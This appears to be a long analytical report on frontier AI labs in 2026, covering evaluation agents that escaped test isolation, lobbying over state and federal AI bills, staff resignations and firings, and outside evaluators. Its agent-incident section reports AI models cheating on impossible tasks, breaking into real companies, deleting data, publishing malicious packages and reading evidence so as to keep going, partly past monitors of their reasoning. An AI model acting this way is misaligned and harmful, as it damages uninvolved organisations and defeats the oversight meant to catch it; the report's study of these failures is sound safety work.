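According to Mint, Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including other AI labs that trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33 billion. If the same share applied throughout, these customers paid it between $1.65 billion and $2.3 billion in that time.

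The estimate covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure distillation specifically, let alone attempts to cause a catastrophe. It's a share of revenue, so a few very heavy users could account for much of it. Even so, it means Anthropic's enforcement staff had failed to keep out a large amount of business that the company considers illegitimate.

A lab loses income whenever it bans a paying customer, and most of the benefit of stopping a dangerous one goes to other people. Distillation is a partial exception because it helps the lab's rivals, so even a selfish lab has a reason to stop it. An enforcement team that reports to managers with sales targets may find it harder to ban a large customer who merely looks suspicious.

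### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation that included some impossible tasks, according to The CyberWire. When its agents found that the tasks were impossible, they looked for ways to cheat. They escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Semafor reports that they broke into at least five companies in all.

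METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Semafor described the outcome as the theft of the test's answers, while METR thought the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. In either case, the agents were trying to do well on the test, and their behaviour resembled the reward hacking that alignment researchers study in much less dangerous settings.

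Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. This was a basic failure of OpenAI's monitoring, because a lab that runs more than a thousand hacking agents should be the first to know when they get out. The company later added monitoring and paused some training. Kahn (2026) argued that OpenAI's technical reports on the attack should make every company rethink how it secures AI agents.

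OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July, staff began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had found three incidents, which Anthropic described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, had left a connection open.

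Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

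The first search had missed a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. Staff found this in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

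Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models had said they believed.

Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the original had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue with its task.

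If the models had made an honest mistake, engineers could have fixed the problem by closing the connection. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also wants models that behave well when isolation fails. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they may behave differently on the real internet.

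Anthropic has since added monitoring, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and set requirements for partners who run models without the usual cyber safeguards. When it tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that can block an action as it happens caught them reliably. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Anthropic built the monitors after it knew what they had to catch. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated.

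Containment, the work of keeping a model inside the systems it is supposed to use, now involves most of the groups in this field. Evaluation staff have to specify which targets are allowed and give the model a way to stop if a task is impossible. Security engineers have to test every route to the internet, including those at outside partners. Alignment researchers have to find out why a model continued after signs that it was doing real damage. Somebody also has to watch the model during the test.

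OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer, so these problems weren't confined to one test. Semafor adds that companies connect most commercial AI to the internet, which makes isolation irrelevant once a model is in ordinary use. Isolation still matters during tests, when the model may be new and its usual safeguards are switched off.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

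The labs discovered these problems at very different speeds.

| Case | Began | Lab found out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets at Google | May 2022 | 19 months later | An alert about some of the uploads |
| Recorder at OpenAI | About 28 September 2026 | 2 days later | Security staff found the device |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 9 days later | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then linked it to its agents |
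| Anthropic's first three agent incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | About 3 months later | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth agent incident | January 2026 | About 7 months later | Collecting records for METR |

The table can't give an average because it leaves out undiscovered cases. Labs also keep some cases they discover private, as OpenAI did for more than a year after the 2023 intrusion. Hired or invited hackers are overrepresented in the public record because they want people to know what they did.

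Successful defences are just as hard to count, partly because a lab may not want to reveal which of its alarms worked. The public cases therefore can't show how many thefts security staff prevent.

Counting publicly reported incidents can make a safer lab look worse. Suppose one lab suffers ten intrusions, notices two and announces one, while another suffers four and notices and announces all of them. The second lab is safer and more honest, but its public record is four times as long. Anthropic's public record would also be shorter if its staff had not reviewed old transcripts that none of the affected organisations had asked about.

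## Lobbying: what the public record shows

The incidents of 2026 gave lawmakers new reasons to regulate AI companies, and the companies' lobbyists were already trying to influence what the laws would require. Lobbying could affect risk more widely than most safety work, for better or worse, because a law also applies to labs that employ hardly any safety staff.

### What government-affairs staff do

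Government-affairs staff brief officials, draft and negotiate the text of bills, prepare executives to testify and help direct the company's political spending. They are useful to officials largely because they learn about developments early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), told the Senate Judiciary Committee that working at the frontier put the company in a strong position to "see ahead and warn about risks".

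Officials may then ask a company to draft legislation based on its ideas. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described one such request in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said policymakers who had heard Anthropic's proposals wanted to know how they would look as a bill, so his team wrote one and shared it with a few congressional offices.

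Small differences in wording can decide which companies a law covers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance was halving about every eight months. If that continues, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model 16 months later with a quarter of the calculations, and the law wouldn't apply. A lobbyist who understands training can point this out, and can also see which definition would exempt their employer.

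Writing a workable law takes more than knowing the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal policy because it reads as a list of duties, even though some of them can't start until others are in place.

### What the spending figures leave out

Companies that lobby the federal government report every quarter how much they spent, who lobbied for them and which subjects those lobbyists raised. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), so its average rate of spending more than doubled. But companies don't have to report which side their lobbyists took, so higher spending could mean more pressure for or against strict rules.

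A lab's lobbying could have little to do with safety. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 over the past year lobbying in California for policies that favour building data centres. Lobbying like this may help the company grow faster, and the federal totals don't include it.

They also leave out what trade associations do for their members. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. An association can take a position like this without its members having to defend it in public.

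Election spending is separate from lobbying. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state-by-state AI rules, while Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist quoted by Mowshowitz. A company's lobbyist may therefore ask a legislator for a stricter rule while its executives fund efforts to defeat the rule's supporters.

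### What labs asked for and what happened

California's SB 1047 lets outsiders compare a lab's requests with changes to a bill. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, for amendments. The next month, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, and dropped plans for a new state agency.

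Amendments that weakened the bill's enforcement won over Anthropic, which told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, while repeating that it would prefer a federal law. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill would require large developers to publish their safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. Developers that failed to comply would face fines.

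The bill became law and increased the legal duties of every large developer. It probably burdened Anthropic less than it did some rivals, because Anthropic had had a public scaling policy since 2023. The endorsement may still be sincere, but supporting a rule a company already mostly follows is weaker evidence of public spirit than supporting one that would stop its next model.

The labs don't always lobby together. In 2026, a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would have required large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal set Anthropic against other big tech companies.

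Most of the federal argument is about preemption, in which a federal law removes the states' power to make their own rules on a subject. In 2025, Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years without setting federal safety rules in their place. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Given that margin, senators would almost certainly have rejected it even without Anthropic's opposition.

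Obernolte and Trahan offered states better terms in June 2026, when they released a draft that would set federal rules and limit state laws about AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the limit on state laws had already brought Trahan significant criticism. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should pass a similar bill only if it had narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

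The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed exempting stricter state laws from preemption. In five months, the preemption in the leading House bill had become much less favourable to companies that want a single national set of rules.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable.

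Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company's retreat from its voluntary promises could be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Such a retreat could easily happen, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened written safety commitments before.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and allow regular examinations by outside evaluators. A company spokesperson said it represented the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic had been promoting since June. The company declined to say how widely it had pitched the bill, according to The Business Times'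 *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, though better in some areas. The table combines his comparison with one by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

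| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need to meet standards and get a licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Regulators' power to write new rules | Very strong | Almost none |
| Emergency shutdown | Stronger powers | Weaker powers |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |
| States' power to suspend a dangerous model | Kept | Apparently meant to end |
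| Rules on security, escapes and automated AI research | Weaker | Stronger |

The draft let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock expects that without licensing, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He writes that Anthropic obviously trusts itself to choose good evaluators, but asks whether it trusts OpenAI to do the same.

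### Stopping a model under the draft

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator who concluded, for example, that a model was about to help someone release a new virus would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Department of Commerce. Under the bill, only that department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Robert Wiblin, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case.

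The government would have to establish a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

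Wiblin reports that an order would expire after 45 days and that the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Keeping a model switched off for a year would therefore take nine successful applications. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the government would have a 39 percent chance of winning all nine. In practice, a judge who had granted one order would probably be more likely to grant the next, but the lab would have nine chances to find a weakness in the case.

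A short limit makes sense if a lab can fix the fault within weeks, and it restrains an official who abuses the power. It works less well if nobody knows how to make the model safe.

The word "imminent" may be an even larger obstacle. Wiblin thinks it's unclear whether a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction next year would be enough for an order. The researchers best able to see a danger far ahead might prove that it was serious but not that it was imminent.

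The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and Mowshowitz argues that thresholds this high would leave the government unable to respond to such a warning. According to Cimino, however, the draft required a lab to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. The government would have learned of the attack, but might not have been able to stop the models. But the test concerns future harm, so a minor incident could in theory justify an order if it revealed a much greater danger.

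### Who else could act

The draft would have overridden most of California's SB 53 and the other main state laws on frontier AI, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Another clause listed the states' power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, whether by law, court order or other means, but the drafters hadn't connected it to the part that overrides state law. Wiblin points out that states would therefore have kept this power under the leaked wording, though he sees no reason for the clause unless Anthropic meant to remove the power.

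If the clause worked as it seems intended to, a Commerce Secretary who did nothing could leave everyone else unable to act. Wiblin suggests leaving the power with the states for now, or letting state attorneys general take cases to the same court. The second option would remove the dependence on one official but wouldn't make the case easier to prove, so Congress would also have to change the standard of proof.

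Anthropic has reasons to fear giving the federal government more power. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Wiblin accepts that hostile officials might use wide discretion to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. Bullock thinks someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the shutdown power for this reason. He also gives Anthropic some credit for proposing a "pretty reasonable" bill when other labs hadn't.

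Distrust of the president explains a high standard for federal action, but not taking power away from the states. If the federal government might abuse or neglect its authority, state authority becomes more useful. A single set of national rules would be simpler for companies, but Anthropic would need a stronger reason than that to prevent a state from stopping an imminent catastrophe.

### Anthropic's defence and change of position

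Cimino defended the draft a few days after the leak. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, he said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. The draft preserved child protection and whistleblower laws, as well as ordinary liability for harm. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit state regulation, so a bill might need some preemption to succeed.

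He took the casualty and damage thresholds from existing California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He wanted courts to be able to order shutdowns quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces or chemicals, without making the power easy to abuse. Mowshowitz replies that under American workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants AI law to work the same way, so that a model is stopped before the case is argued.

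Cimino's strongest point was that the draft let a court stop a lab from using a model internally as well as from releasing it. Mowshowitz calls this a big improvement on earlier rules. If courts could act only once a model was released, they would be too late to stop one that escaped during testing.

Anthropic's June framework makes the preemption harder to defend. In it, the company asked Congress not to override state law without a federal system at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals. Alex Bores, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the October draft was weaker than the framework and in some places weaker than existing state law, so it did not meet Anthropic's own condition.

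By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino promised to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. Wiblin noticed that this promise still didn't cover a state's power to order a shutdown.

Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to exceed it in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the new rules.

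Amodei now proposed letting the government block a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads the proposals as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities, even if no disaster was imminent. That would remove one of the main obstacles in the October draft. Amodei also suggested that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself.

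Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei has called for a slowdown but still considers a complete pause both impossible and undesirable.

### Expertise and loyalty

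The case for working on policy inside a lab is that lawmakers need people who know what the models can do and which rules a company could follow. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had focused on transparency laws and export controls because stronger measures had seemed politically impossible. He argued that these measures were not enough now that Claude Mythos Preview had shown what frontier models could do in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he then called for mandatory tests covering cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A lobbyist who learns of such capabilities early can help lawmakers respond sooner.

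Passing any bill may also require compromise. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and the president can veto them. A lobbyist who knows which concession would win four Republican votes could turn a strict bill that would fail into a slightly weaker one that passes.

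Outsiders can't easily tell a necessary concession from one that merely helps the company. Anthropic circulated its draft shortly before an election that was likely to strengthen supporters of regulation. Mowshowitz had warned against this kind of deal, in which a Republican Congress uses its last weeks to override state laws in return for weak federal rules. Whatever Anthropic intended, a deal that was worse for the public would also have been easier on its business.

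Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. Earning that much would take almost 12 years at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. A law that could stop training for several months would threaten that plan, and the company would still have to pay for most of the computing power.

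Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his financial interests can't be aligned, so the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. His evidence is that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slower industry but not to delay selling Anthropic's shares. The argument is persuasive about who should have the final say, but it doesn't show that lawmakers should ignore what lab staff tell them. Lawmakers can use the information staff provide while assuming that their recommendations may favour the company.

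A company pays its lobbyists to present its position, so conflict with their own views is part of the job. A lobbyist who privately thinks the states should keep their powers may have to ask Congress to take those powers away. A researcher, by contrast, can publish a result that embarrasses the company, if managers allow it.

### How one person could change a lab's position

A policy employee has the most influence before a proposal leaves the company. Someone has to turn a general aim, such as letting the government stop dangerous models, into a standard of proof, a time limit and a list of people who can go to court. Executives may not study every clause. One careful person could have added state attorneys general to Anthropic's draft or questioned the 45-day limit, and the company might have accepted either change without much argument.

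Few other employees had this opportunity. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted the draft so privately that people inside and outside the company could hardly object. A safety researcher who disagreed with the draft may have learned of it from *Politico*.

Lobbyists can also tell executives that the politics have changed. If legislators will now accept a stricter law, a company gains little by asking for a weak one and may lose legislators' trust. Lobbyists would give this advice in private messages and meetings, so the public record can't show how often they do or how often executives listen.

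The change in Anthropic's position between October and November has several possible causes. Before Amodei's essay appeared, safety advocates attacked the draft, Democrats won the election, and Trahan announced that stricter state laws would survive under her bill. Policy staff may also have argued for the change, but nobody has published evidence that a particular employee caused it. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure because he thought the policy team would probably listen, but he did not report what staff had already done.

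Someone choosing where to work can also use the record to compare how directly different jobs influence legislation. Trahan's office could change the preemption clause in its own proposal without any company's permission, while a lobbyist at Anthropic who wanted the same change would have had to persuade first the company and then a legislator.

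## Testimony of staff and findings of outside assessors

People who have worked on safety at a lab can describe whether managers listen to its safety staff, which lobbying records and published rules can't show. Many have done so after leaving. Since the summer of 2026, labs have also let in a few outside assessors, who can check some of what staff and executives say.

### Who left, and what they objected to

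OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

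Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained. Goldman (2024) published his estimate in *Exodus at OpenAI*, along with the company's reply that it was proud of its safety record. Some members of the dissolved team continued similar projects in other departments.

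Kokotajlo complained that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what researchers could publish, and that colleagues had become reluctant to publish work on the risks of AGI. He still thought he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, though he wished he had left sooner.

In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some AI researchers believed their own products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

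A lab could address Leike's complaint by giving his team more chips and Kokotajlo's by letting researchers publish, but neither change would satisfy someone who thinks companies are building these systems too fast. Staff at several major developers raised this concern over the summer by signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. The signatories included Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

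After Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing the most advanced research, but neither committed his company to slowing down alone. More concretely, both men promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

Wiblin thinks staff pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort put into it. He thinks it works because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that staff who lose faith in the company will leave and that others won't replace them. The events of September fit his theory, but executives may have been responding to politicians and the public, whom the attack had also alarmed.

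### An objection to trial and error

The most detailed complaint came from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, he had worked there for more than three years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and supervised the safety reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds problems as people use it, and improves the safeguards. He argued that trial and error more or less guarantees occasional failures, which become more serious as the models become more capable. If a rapid gain in ability led to an irreversible loss of control, there might be no second attempt.

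Robinson used the September escape as an example because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security in response to the Hugging Face attack. The monitor alerted people, as it should have, but failed to shut the model down automatically. He noted that Anthropic had also accidentally disabled some of its own safeguards through incorrect settings. He therefore blamed the fast, flexible style of work the companies share more than any one company's negligence.

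Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him calling for AI companies to rely more on safety experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers design systems so that a single mistake or broken part doesn't cause a disaster. He also wanted the companies to develop the science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before they build much more capable ones.

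OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. The last point is true, but the 11-day pause came only after a model had escaped, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising. The safety cases that OpenAI now requires for training runs are a better answer to that criticism, because staff have to write them before the run starts.

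Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. He counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and alleged that the company's culture puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on his allegations. If the case continues, it might bring out internal records that show whether Robinson's description is fair.

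### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. A week later it called them to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The two sides agree on most of the events but disagree about the reason for the firings.

The background was an argument about whether people will be able to keep reading models' written reasoning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged companies to preserve this ability. The following summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted an agreement under which companies would rule out such designs.

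Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's draft in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the story confused. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says the company's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear.

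OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

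Wang says the company gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

Wiblin found these explanations weak and suspected they were a pretext, partly because each person heard a different one. He added that OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust without saying what it was. His suspicion is reasonable but unproven. A lab has to investigate when somebody leaks the design of its best model, and it may be unable to describe the evidence without revealing more secrets. Perhaps the three did break a rule and their managers were glad of the excuse.

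The conflict was over how much outsiders could know. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI ignored its safety staff, since the chief scientist had access to the proposal, Balesni could take it to a board member, and research leaders have said they agree that preserving readable reasoning needs an industry-wide commitment. A researcher who wants such a commitment has to talk to people at other organisations, but OpenAI hasn't made public what these three did wrong, so their colleagues can't easily tell which conversations are safe.

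Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to speak to outside groups or raise concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but people would probably become more cautious even if the dismissals were justified. In October, the three wrote to OpenAI's board and urged it to work with external safety organisations.

### Who speaks in public

People who resign in protest are seldom typical of their colleagues. Suppose 100 people work on safety at a lab and 20 of them think managers ignore their advice. If five of the 20 resign and publish their reasons while everyone else says nothing, every public statement will be critical, even though most of the staff are content. The same five statements could also come from a lab where 80 people are unhappy and nearly all of them stay.

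Those who stay have reasons to keep quiet, including confidentiality agreements and their shares in the company. Kokotajlo also warned that incentives and majority opinion shape which views seem reasonable at a lab. He thought this was why each company concluded that humanity would be better off if that company won the race.

Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, according to a post by Zvi Mowshowitz. The pledge makes it harder to accuse him of speaking for personal gain, though he could be sincere and still be wrong. Outside experts disagree about the danger. Goldman noted in 2024 that three prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought fears of a threat to humanity were exaggerated.

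Testimony is most useful when others can check part of it. Outsiders can ask whether an alarm stopped a model automatically, but they can't measure whether a culture is too optimistic. They can also compare accounts from people with different motives. OpenAI, in its own incident report, and its critics agree that a model reached the internet in September, so their dispute is over what the escape implies about the company.

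### Grades based mostly on documents

Outside raters assess every company on the same questions, so their findings do not depend on witnesses who may be disgruntled. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades companies using published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−.

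In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that METR, Apollo Research and other outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". A grader can learn from this answer that testing took place, but not what the testers asked for and didn't get, or whether a manager changed anything because of the findings.

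A company can therefore raise its grade by writing more down, even if its staff behave no differently. Ratings are still useful for finding companies that publish almost nothing, because a lab with good practices has little reason to hide all of them. The 2025 grades also predate the agents' escapes, the weakened pledges and the pauses of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the companies now.

### From a few days on site to a desk in the office

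Until recently, outside testers mostly examined models that labs sent them, on the labs' terms. METR (2026) disclosed that it signed a nondisclosure agreement when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Readers therefore couldn't know what METR would have published without that requirement.

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to let outsiders investigate its conduct. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, whom METR had hired for the investigation, studied how the agents had behaved. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure the investigators didn't see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that they might not see enough.

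The three initially had two days on site and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

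The inquiry was therefore far from complete, but it had more effect than most internal reports could have. It contributed to Coxon's resignation, and METR's president submitted written testimony about the attack to the US Senate, which an OpenAI employee would normally have needed the company's permission to do.

METR and Redwood Research each also sent one person to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test a closer arrangement. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and its devices stayed in the building. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

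In exercises like this at Anthropic and OpenAI, METR staff found new weaknesses in the companies' internal monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic went further and announced that METR staff had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the evidence, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read that evidence in private and tell the public what conclusion it supports.

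Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with them, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

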